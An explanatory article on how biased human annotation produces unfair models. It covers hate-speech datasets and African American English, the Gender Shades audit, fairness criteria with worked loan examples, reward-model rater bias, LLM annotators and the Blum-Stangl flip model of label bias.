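# Biased human annotation as a source of unfair models, and what the Gender Shades audit shows

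## Labels, annotators and unequal error rates

Supervised machine learning builds a program from examples instead of hand-written rules. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a message, with a label, which is the answer the program should give. A training procedure adjusts the program, known as a model, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then runs the model on inputs that nobody has labelled.

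Annotators label many datasets by assigning each example to a category. They may be crowdworkers earning a few cents a batch, doctors or other experts, or the researchers themselves. Their mistakes can affect some groups of people more than others. Annotator bias is the tendency to label similar cases differently depending on the group they concern. In an example from *The Gold in Bias* (2026), annotators who expect engineers to be men label too many pictures of engineers as male, and the model learns to associate the job with men. The result may be an accuracy gap, a difference in the model's error rate between two groups. Accuracy gaps have other causes too, and much of the work in this area is distinguishing between them.

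Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial gender classification systems, which classify a face image as "female" or "male". All three had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. The audit could not establish whether biased labels contributed to this, because it examined only the systems' outputs and the companies' documentation did not identify the training data.

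### From a tweet to a test score

Researchers make many decisions about a dataset before anyone labels it. For *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) collected 32 million tweets in the spring of 2017 to build a dataset for detecting abuse. They removed spam, retweets and anything not in English. Abusive tweets are rare (between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the category), so a random sample would have contained few for a model to learn from. The researchers therefore took about 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 that a sentiment program had scored as strongly negative and that contained at least one word from a list of offensive terms.

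Annotators had to confirm that they had read a definition of each category. There were seven categories at first: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. The team ran a trial on 88 tweets that earlier annotators had marked as inappropriate, with at least ten people and usually about twenty judging each one. Despite the definitions, the annotators mostly disagreed about which kind of abuse each tweet contained. The team then dropped cyberbullying, which hardly anyone chose, and merged offensive and aggressive into abusive, leaving four categories. What "abusive" means in this dataset therefore depends partly on which distinctions crowdworkers could make.

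Five crowdworkers judged each of the 80,000 tweets, and the most common answer became the label. At least four of the five agreed on 55.9% of the tweets, and three agreed on another 36.6%. For the remaining 7.5%, the winning label had only two votes. The final label doesn't show whether the annotators split or all five agreed. Founta and colleagues also recorded that two thirds of the annotators were men and nearly half came from Venezuela, though the tweets were in English.

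Datasets differ in how many annotators label each item. RAF-DB, a collection of facial expressions, has about 40 annotators per image. *AfriHate* (2025), a hate speech dataset in African languages, has three or four votes per tweet, and for some languages one of those votes is a label from a pre-annotation step.

Founta and colleagues published their labelled tweets for others to use. A developer who uses such a dataset will usually split it. For instance, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, put 80% of most of their datasets into training, 10% into validation (checking and tuning the model along the way) and 10% into a final test. The model learns from the training data, then classifies the test examples without being given their labels. Its accuracy is the share of its predictions that match those labels.

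AffectNet is a collection of about a million face photographs from the web. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021), annotators sorted about 420,000 of the faces by expression, and a neural network trained on those labels reached an average accuracy of 65%. The network then labelled about 550,000 more faces by itself, so its errors became part of the dataset's labels.

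When human annotators supply the test labels, accuracy measures how often the model agrees with them. If the same pool of people labelled the training and test examples, and they tend to misjudge one group in the same way, a model can learn their errors, and those errors will count as correct answers on the test.

### Noise, bias and the wrong target

An annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button, regardless of who wrote the tweet, adds random label noise, meaning errors that have no consistent direction and occur at the same rate in every group. A majority vote removes much of this noise because five people seldom mislabel the same tweet by accident. Chen and Joo report that researchers generally assumed errors in crowdsourced image labels were of this harmless kind.

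Label bias is systematic error that differs between groups. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were made aware that it was in African American English. Without that prompt, the labels were biased against people who write in the dialect. Majority voting does not fix this, because annotators who share a misreading will outvote the one who does not. Label bias can also arise when annotators are not at fault. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) also lists guidelines, labelling tools and automated first drafts among the things that affect label quality, and any of these can vary with the group in the picture.

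Composition bias occurs when the mix of people or things in a dataset differs from the population the model will be used on, even if every label is correct. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing face-image benchmarks and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A system could fail badly on darker faces and still score well on either benchmark.

Chen and Joo use probability to distinguish composition bias from label bias. A dataset with inputs X and labels Y is unbiased if its joint distribution P(X, Y) matches reality. Composition bias distorts P(X), the mix of inputs, while label bias distorts P(Y | X), the labels given the inputs. Adding more or different images does not correct label bias. The two biases can also hide each other. If the women in a photo collection smile less than the men, but annotators are more willing to call a woman happy,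 the share of "happy" labels could be equal for both sexes, and the collection would look unbiased despite having both biases.

Which fault does more harm depends on the data, but when Ceccon and colleagues artificially introduced both into seven datasets, label bias harmed fairness more.

A dataset can also have accurate labels for the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The program was meant to find people with great health needs, but the label in its training data was medical spending, which insurers record in detail. Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar spending, at the median score $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But with the number of chronic illnesses held constant,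 spending on Black patients was on average $1,801 less per year. At the score where the program enrolled patients automatically, Black patients therefore had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

The researchers could see the program's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it predicted, which outsiders seldom can, so the evidence for this mechanism is strong. They also trained new models on different labels. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Parikh and colleagues and Ceccon and colleagues both cite the case as an example of label bias, which is accurate if the spending figures are read as a measure of illness. The remedy differs from the one for biased annotation, though, because no annotator misjudged anything and rechecking the bills would not have removed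 the bias.

### Counting errors in two groups

An overall error rate combines false positives and false negatives, which fairness criteria treat separately. In a hypothetical example, a lender tests a model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and knows who repaid.

| | Group A, repaid | Group A, defaulted | Group B, repaid | Group B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 48 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
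| Model rejects | 12 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Repayment is the positive outcome here. The true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model accepts, is 80% in group A (48 of 60) and 60% in group B (24 of 40). The false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that it wrongly accepts, is 20% in both groups (8 of 40 in A and 12 of 60 in B). The model errs on 20 of the 100 people in group A and 28 of the 100 in group B, an accuracy gap of 8 percentage points.

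*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two of the common fairness criteria. Here, Y = 1 means repayment, Ŷ = 1 means the model's approval, and G is the group.

- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). People who repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The model fails, with 80% against 60%.
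- Equalized odds requires the same equation and also its counterpart for Y = 0, so that false positive rates match too. The model passes on the false positives and fails on the true ones, so it fails overall.
- Demographic parity, an older criterion, ignores the outcome and requires equal approval rates: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The model approves 56 people in group A and 36 in group B, and fails again.

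A model can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose the lender loosens the rule for group B until the model approves 32 of the 40 who repaid and 24 of the 60 who defaulted. The true positive rate in group B rises to 80% and total approvals rise to 56, so equal opportunity and demographic parity now hold. Equalized odds does not hold, because the false positive rate in group B has doubled to 40%. The accuracy gap has also grown, from 8 points to 12.

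Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect model when the groups' actual outcomes differ. For example, a lender who correctly predicted every repayment in the table would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. But demographic parity doesn't need labels, and Ceccon and colleagues consider it most relevant where trustworthy labels are hard to get.

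That matters because the other two criteria are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are correct. Hardt and colleagues assume that the true outcome is known. Without repayment records, the lender might rely on loan officers' opinions of who was a good risk. If the officers wrongly marked down the same 16 borrowers in group B whom the model rejects, the group would appear to have 24 good borrowers, all of them approved, and a true positive rate of 100%. Its false positive rate would drop to 12 of 76, about 16%. The model would then seem to favour group B, even though it treats that group worse.

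### Records, measurements and judgements

The usual protection against biased labels is to check them against reference labels, which come from a more trusted source or measurement. Some tasks have no reference labels, and calling labels "biased" means something different for those tasks.

Some labels can be checked against a record, such as whether a loan was repaid or, often, who a person is. Buolamwini and Gebru took their test images from the official portraits of members of parliament, whose identities are known. If an annotator doing face matching, a different task from gender classification, says that two of these portraits show the same person, a researcher can check this on the parliament's website. With labels like these, researchers can measure bias by comparing the annotators' answers with the record to see whether the error rate is higher for one group or the errors lean in one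 direction. The gender labels in the same audit are harder to check, because the annotators relied on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, and the companies' documentation left unclear whether "female" and "male" referred to gender identity or biological sex.

Facial expressions have a partial reference. Nobody can look up whether the stranger in a web photograph was happy, but psychologists have a coding system for the movements of facial muscles, and it defines a happy expression by two of them together: raised cheeks with narrowed eyes, and lip corners pulled up and outward. Chen and Joo use these movements to define bias. The labels are unbiased if, among faces with the same movements, annotators call men and women happy equally often:

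P(happy | movements, man) = P(happy | movements, woman).

Here bias means unequal treatment of faces that match on the measured movements, and the claim is weaker than one based on a record. Chen and Joo detected the movements with software, which was right about 86% of the time for the cheeks and 89% for the lips on 24,600 images that experts had coded by hand. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women, so the measurement is imprecise but apparently doesn't favor either gender. It also describes what a face is doing, which is not quite the same as what the person feels.

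Labels for offensiveness can't be checked against a record or a measurement. Reasonable people disagree about whether a joke is abusive, and no further fact would show who is wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset creators should choose between two aims. Descriptive annotation records what annotators believe, including where they disagree, while prescriptive annotation requires them all to apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out.

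Under the prescriptive aim, an annotator can still make errors by departing from the guidelines, and the labels are biased if these errors are more common for some groups. The guidelines may also be unfair, and careful annotators will then reproduce that unfairness. *HateDay* (2024) follows this approach with three annotators per tweet, and all three agreed on 93.4% of tweets. This figure is less impressive than it looks because the tweets were sampled at random, and most random tweets are plainly harmless. Even complete agreement would show only that the annotators interpreted the guidelines the same way.

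When the aim is descriptive, annotators have no rule to break, so bias depends on whose opinions the dataset contains. The annotators may differ from the people the model will affect. Taking the majority label can also systematically underrepresent annotators who hold minority views, as *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) points out. The same problem affects chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's choices between alternative answers. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), earlier research on annotators shows that variation in labels often has a structure, so differences between raters in such data are not necessarily noise.

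## How annotators' bias gets into training labels

An annotator can give only the answers that a task allows. In 2017 Davidson and colleagues published about 25,000 labelled tweets, which many researchers have used to study online abuse. Their crowdworkers had to label each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) criticises this scheme as too restrictive, because annotators can't label a tweet as both hateful and offensive. For that study, annotators relabelled tweets from the dataset using several layouts. One layout put all three options on a single screen, while others split the questions about hate speech and offensive language over two screens or reversed their order. The researchers trained a separate model on the labels from each layout, and the layout affected the models' performance.

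*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) describes a similar experiment with language models as the annotators. It uses twelve defensible versions of the task, which differ in details such as the order of the questions and whether the model also reports its confidence. A dataset's creators normally pick one version, and nobody can tell from the finished labels what another would have produced.

Categories can also affect groups unequally. If "offensive" covers any swearing, for instance, annotators will apply it to more posts from people who swear casually among friends.

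Workers tend to imitate the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) looked at datasets for which crowdworkers write the questions. In one of these, QASC, the phrase "What is" appeared in 57% of the example questions in the instructions and in 48% of the questions that workers then wrote. To test whether the examples caused this kind of repetition, the researchers compared data collected with and without examples for two other datasets. The most common pattern was much rarer without examples. The study is about phrasing, not groups of people, but an assumption about a group could spread the same way, for instance if every example of an abusive post were in one dialect.

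Some developers deliberately use instructions and recruitment to pass on their own judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings in 2022. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such screening removes careless workers but can also remove the people most likely to notice that the researchers have misread something.

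### Tweets without their authors

Annotators usually see a text without knowing who wrote it or to whom. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about a chat. The message may be part of grooming if an unknown adult sent it, or it may concern a surprise present if an older sibling did. An annotator who sees only the words has to guess which it is.

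Sap and colleagues studied this problem in 2019 for African American English, in which some words that outsiders find offensive are harmless or friendly. They used the tweet datasets compiled by Davidson and colleagues and by Founta and colleagues. Neither dataset records users' race, so the team used a program that estimates, from a tweet's words, the probability that it is in African American English. Other researchers had trained the program on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census data.

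That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the first dataset (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the first dataset, the correlation with "hate speech" was slightly negative (−0.06), so the link to dialect came from the broader "offensive" label. The second dataset had a weak correlation with "hateful" (0.14), which fell to 0.05 when the researchers removed tweets containing one particular reclaimed slur. No single word accounted for the other correlations.

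Correlations like these don't prove that the annotators were wrong. Davidson and colleagues found their tweets by searching for terms from an online database of hate speech, and Founta and colleagues added tweets with offensive words to a random sample. The African American English in both datasets may therefore be coarser than usual.

Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each dataset and counted how often it wrongly assigned a category to tweets in each dialect, treating the annotators' labels as correct. "White-aligned" English here means wording the dialect program associates with White Americans.

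| Source of labels | Category wrongly predicted | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson and colleagues | None | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African American English far more often than White-aligned tweets, and more often missed White-aligned tweets that annotators had marked. Yet the first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), so someone comparing only accuracy would have concluded that it served users of African American English better. Its accuracy and false positive rate together imply that annotators had labelled at least 87% of the African American English test tweets offensive, so a classifier that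 nearly always predicted "offensive" would usually agree with them.

The researchers also ran the classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being "offensive", against 18.5% for tweets in White-aligned English. The second gave probabilities of 24.6% and 11.4% for "abusive". Another collection came from survey participants who had reported their own race, so the researchers did not have to infer dialect. The gaps were smaller but in the same direction, at 20.0% against 13.5% for "offensive" and 10.8% against 7.4% for "abusive". Interpreting these gaps as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but did not test it.

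The last experiment tested the annotators directly. Crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet and different workers in each of three conditions. A control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| Question | Text only | With dialect | With likely race |
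|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings on the first question, but only race did so on the second. This is the part of the study that traces an effect to the annotators, because the tweets stayed the same and only the information around them changed.

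The reason the ratings changed is less clear. In the two groups with extra information, the instructions explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, and the workers saw examples with answers. The instructions also warned that workers whose answers differed greatly from what the researchers wanted might get less work in future. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, while others may have done as they were told. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were White, and the dialect was again an estimate. The experiment also had no reference label for offensiveness, so it shows that context changes the answers but not which answers are right.

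Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar result in another 2019 study, which tested classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Sabadin and colleagues report that all five classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English. Both 2019 studies cover datasets and classifiers from the 2010s, so their percentages don't measure the error rates of current moderation systems.

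### Annotators' identities and beliefs

Recruiting different annotators might reduce misreadings of a dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested how much annotators' identities and beliefs affect their ratings. In the first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts: five in African American English, five containing swearing, and five expressing prejudice against Black people. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs.

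The higher people scored on the scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the prejudiced posts (r = −0.57, or about a third of the variation in ratings). People with higher scores rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, or less than 1% of the variation. No belief or identity the researchers measured was significantly associated with how offensive people found these posts.

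Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they rated posts in African American English (a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, p > 0.1). Only about 80 of the participants were Black, and the five posts contained no swearing, so the study could have missed a small difference or one that appears only with stronger language.

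The second study was closer to ordinary dataset work. Six of its 173 annotators rated each of the 571 posts. The posts in African American English could include swearing and reclaimed slurs. Conservative annotators rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The annotators' race again had no effect.

Since everyone in the first study rated the same posts, the differences in ratings must come from the annotators. Their beliefs may not be the cause, because people with different beliefs also differ in other ways. For African American English, the associations are also too weak to explain more than part of the large gaps in the 2019 study. Annotators can misread an unfamiliar dialect without being hostile to the people who use it. Sap and colleagues point out that some dataset creators gave annotators detailed definitions of toxicity or chose people for their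 liberal views, and that researchers still found bias against the dialect in some of these datasets.

The same paper compares the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For posts prejudiced against Black people, Perspective's scores correlated more closely with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (r = 0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (r = 0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part a pilot. The study's annotators did not label Perspective's training data, so the result describes only the finished model.

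### "Attractive" faces in CelebA

Some image datasets have labels that are just as subjective. CelebA, which researchers often use for face analysis, contains 202,599 celebrity photographs. Each has 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Attractive", "Young" and "Male". The documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels or how annotators resolved doubtful cases. Chen and Joo could at least compare "happy" labels with facial movements, but attractiveness has no external check.

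In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) examined how the "Attractive" label relates to the other 39. They grouped labels that tend to occur together into seven bundles and assigned each photograph to the bundle of which it had the largest share. The biggest contrast was between a bundle of youth, make-up and smiling and a bundle of ageing, facial hair, body size and neckties. The table gives the share of photographs labelled attractive, where "women" means faces that CelebA labels as not male and "men" means faces it labels as male.

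| Bundle | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up, smiling | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Ageing, facial hair, body size, neckties | 5.9% | 9.9% |

Women received the favourable label more often than men overall, and in six of the seven bundles. But moving from the first bundle to the second reduced the odds of the label by about 98% for women and 72% for men. An audit that only counted favourable labels would have found an advantage for women and missed the larger drop in their odds.

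The 5.9% figure should be treated with caution. Very few women fall into the second bundle, because it includes beards, moustaches and the label "Male" itself. The coefficient and standard error that Park and He report correspond to about 119 photographs of women, seven of them labelled attractive. The pattern persisted when they left "Male" out of the grouping, but women and men in the same bundle can still look quite different.

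Park and He do not attribute the pattern to the annotators alone. The celebrity photographs come from an industry that selects people by its own standards for how women and men should age. The label definitions and how traits occur together could also contribute. The study therefore documents a gendered pattern in the labels without tracing it to the annotators. Models that Park and He trained on the labels reproduced some of this pattern. For example, labels for a heavier body counted against women but made little difference for men.

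### Preference ratings and reward models

The raters whose choices help to train a chatbot usually compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts which one they pick. In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If raters consistently prefer one of two equally good answers because of its dialect, the reward model can learn to score that dialect higher, and the chatbot will learn to use it.

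In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced differences between models back to the raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Members of the same group still disagreed a good deal. Agreement on toxicity within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

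The team then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, using a method that learns from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by an average of 0.035. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Because the training procedure was the same each time, these differences can be attributed to whose ratings the models learned from.

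Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet their ratings produced models with less of it. One possible reason is that generous ratings leave less for training to correct. The measurement could also play a part, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but they may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness more closely than another's. The effects were also modest. Using a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one changed toxicity by a similar amount (0.044), and training on every rating instead of the majority's changed it by more (0.084).

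Raters' backgrounds don't always affect their judgements. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose which of two actions was preferable, giving about 23,000 judgements. Their tendency to choose actions that showed a particular trait was consistent across all recorded demographic groups.

For dialect, researchers have mostly tested finished reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based programs to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. They compared how 17 reward models chose between the answers in each version. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the standard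 English answers higher than the translations, even when the prompt was in African American English.

The translations may account for some of this, since human judges found one translation program's output only moderately natural. When the researchers used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also weak, because the texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

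Even the accuracy drop can't be traced to prejudiced raters. Mire and colleagues note that most preference datasets have little documentation of who rated them. They also found little African American English in the datasets, so composition bias could have made the models worse at judging it even if every rater was fair.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found weaker and less consistent preferences in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem, with the problem written in either standard English or African American English. On average, scores were slightly higher for standard English in algorithm problems and for African American English in planning problems. Elle also tested nine base models, which are language models not yet trained on human preferences, and African American English was harder for all nine to predict. Part of the disadvantage therefore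 seems to exist before raters are involved, although Elle did not train any models and could not establish when it arises.

A reward model usually starts as one of these language models and can keep some of the original's leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The gap shrank with more preference data, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons. With a third starting model, Qwen, even that many comparisons did not close the gap.

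Christian and colleagues studied values, not the treatment of social groups, but their reward models differed even though the ratings were the same. A bias in a reward model is therefore weak evidence about its raters unless someone has also varied the raters, as Ali and colleagues did.

### Language models as annotators

A model that labels new data, like the one that labelled part of AffectNet, can also spread annotators' errors. If someone had used the 2019 classifiers from Sap and colleagues to label the 56 million tweets, the classifiers would have labelled tweets in African American English as offensive about twice as often as those in White-aligned English. Researchers now often use general-purpose language models for this labelling, which follow written instructions without training for the specific task.

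Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 language models from nine organisations between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts, each with the same content in standard American English and in African American English. On average, they called the African American English version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, and its author hireable 31 points less often. Eighteen of the 19 models called the African American English version toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 points.

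The gap for professional tone is the largest but also the most open to interpretation, because many people use "professional" to mean formal standard English. Törnberg replies that African American English has its own complete grammar and that linguistics offers no basis for the penalty. The toxicity gap is smaller but harder to dispute, since changing a message's dialect doesn't make it more hostile.

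In another experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in a biographical text and found much smaller effects. Eighteen of the 19 models were more likely to call a person aggressive if the name was typical of Black Americans, but the difference averaged 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in only one model. But all 19 models rated people with these names as slightly more hireable than people with White-associated names. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected for names, which are easy to audit, but done little about dialect.

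These results don't show where the models learned this behavior. Törnberg blames attitudes in the training data, which could mean ordinary web text, human labels or preference ratings, and the experiments can't distinguish between these sources.

Machine annotators can be erratic as well as biased. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested language models on hate speech in Bangla and found widespread bias, frequent confusion between categories and strong sensitivity to small changes in the instructions. Combining several models' answers could average out some of the erratic ones, but it would do little about the dialect gaps, because nearly all of Törnberg's models were biased in the same direction.

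## What a model learns from biased labels

Biased labels do not always produce a biased model. A model that learns from many examples may make the same decisions even if a fair number of the labels are wrong, up to some limit. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out that limit in a simplified setting, which this section calls the flip model.

### The flip model and its tipping point

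The setting has two groups of people, A and B, and a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview a job applicant. Annotators are biased against group B. Blum and Stangl build the training data in three steps.

1. Each group has a best possible classifier, the rule that makes the fewest errors with the information available about each person. The rules for A and B may differ, but both accept the same share of their group.
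2. Even the best rule makes errors, because people who look identical on paper can turn out differently. Its error rate, η (eta), is the same in both groups, and the same for the people it accepts as for those it rejects. A share 1 − η of the people it accepts are therefore true positives, and so are a share η of the people it rejects.
3. Annotators label everyone in A correctly, and also the true negatives in B. But they record each true positive in B as a negative with probability ν (nu), the flip rate, regardless of anything else about the person.

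A developer then trains a classifier to match the recorded labels as often as possible, with no fairness requirement. Suppose there is plenty of data and the inputs reveal each person's group. For any set of similar people, the classifier does best by predicting whichever label is more common among them.

Among the people in B whom the best rule accepts, the share with a positive label is (1 − η)(1 − ν). While this is above one half, the classifier still learns to accept them, and the flipped labels do no damage. The tipping point comes when

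(1 − η)(1 − ν) < 1/2.

Most of these people now have negative labels, so the classifier makes fewer errors by rejecting them all. It already rejected the rest of B, where the share of positive labels is only η(1 − ν), so it now rejects everyone in B. Its decisions about A stay the same.

The flip rate at the tipping point is 1 − 1/(2(1 − η)), where η is the unavoidable error rate, so less bias is needed to ruin a model when the task is hard. If the best rule never errs, annotators have to flip half of B's positives to reach the tipping point. They have to flip 44% if the unavoidable error rate is 10%, 37.5% if it is 20%, and only 17% if it is 40%.

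For example, suppose that η = 0.2 and ν = 0.4, and that B has 1,000 members, half of whom the best rule accepts.

| Members of B | True positives | True negatives | Positive labels | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 whom the best rule accepts | 400 | 100 | 240 | 260 |
| 500 whom the best rule rejects | 100 | 400 | 60 | 440 |

In the first row, the share of positives falls from 80% to 48%, just past the tipping point. Measured against the recorded labels, the best rule makes 320 errors (the 260 and the 60), while rejecting everyone makes 300 (the 240 and the 60).

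| Classifier for group B | Error on recorded labels | Error on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 32% | 20% |
| Reject everyone | 30% | 50% |

A developer who sets aside part of this dataset as a test set would therefore pick the classifier that rejects everyone, because it would get the best test score. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would only make the developer more confident in that choice. The developer would need reference labels to discover the mistake.

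Biased labels can also make fairness measures misleading. In the earlier loan example, the best rule has a false positive rate of 37% in B (260 of 700) on the recorded labels, although its real rate is 20%, the same as in A. The rule would look too lenient towards B, the group that annotators had marked down. Its true positive rate is 80% on both the recorded and the real labels, because the positives it accepts and the positives it rejects were flipped at the same rate. Some corrections for biased labels rely on this.

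The collapse is sudden because we assumed that everyone the best rule accepts has the same chance of being a true positive. In most real data, some cases are clearer than others. If the classifier follows the majority label for each kind of case, it accepts a person in B only when their true chance of being positive is above 1/(2(1 − ν)). A flip rate of 20% raises this threshold from 50% to 62.5%, and a flip rate of 40% raises it to 83%. As the flip rate rises, the classifier rejects borderline members of B first, so the harm grows gradually.

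Real annotators are also probably more likely to flip labels in some cases than in others. If their errors concentrate on one kind of case, such as tweets containing a particular reclaimed word, the model can get those cases wrong even when the group's average flip rate is low.

### Random noise and unequal noise

Random label noise does less harm. Suppose it flips a share ρ (rho) of all labels, and a yes-or-no classifier has a true error rate of e. Its measured error is then

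e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = e(1 − 2ρ) + ρ.

The first term counts real errors on examples with correct labels, and the second counts correct answers that look wrong because the label was flipped. With ρ at 20%, the best rule from the example again has a measured error of 32%, but rejecting everyone has a measured error of 50%, so the developer picks the right classifier. As long as ρ is below 50%, the classifier with the lower true error also has the lower measured error.

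*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives a version of this formula for any number of classes and proves that no other kind of noise guarantees the right choice for every dataset and every set of candidate models. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) gives one weaker guarantee, showing that choosing by error rate also works when the noise rate varies from case to case, provided that some classifier makes no errors.

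With unlimited data, a model can learn the best rule despite random noise in the labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves this for yes-or-no tasks at noise rates up to 50%, and finds that label errors concentrated in one class typically make the result worse. With limited data, a neural network can memorise individual wrong labels if training goes on too long. Toner and Storkey added random noise to the labels of a dataset of handwritten digits and trained a network for a fixed number of rounds. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 34%. Accuracy was 88% when they instead stopped training once the network no longer improved on separate data, even though that data also had noisy labels.

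They also tried noise that relabeled some classes as particular other classes. When they chose a decision tree by its score on these labels, its accuracy was 18% below the best available. The noise affected neural networks less. Across ten noisy datasets and six training objectives, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training worked about as well as using correct ones in 93% of comparisons. Using noisy labels failed once there was enough noise to change the most common label for an input, as also happens at the tipping point of the flip model.

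Noise can also go in both directions but be more common in one group. Suppose annotators flip 30% of labels in group B and none in A, and a model is wrong about 20% of each group. Its measured error is 20% in A and 38% in B, and the gap of 18 percentage points comes entirely from the annotation errors.

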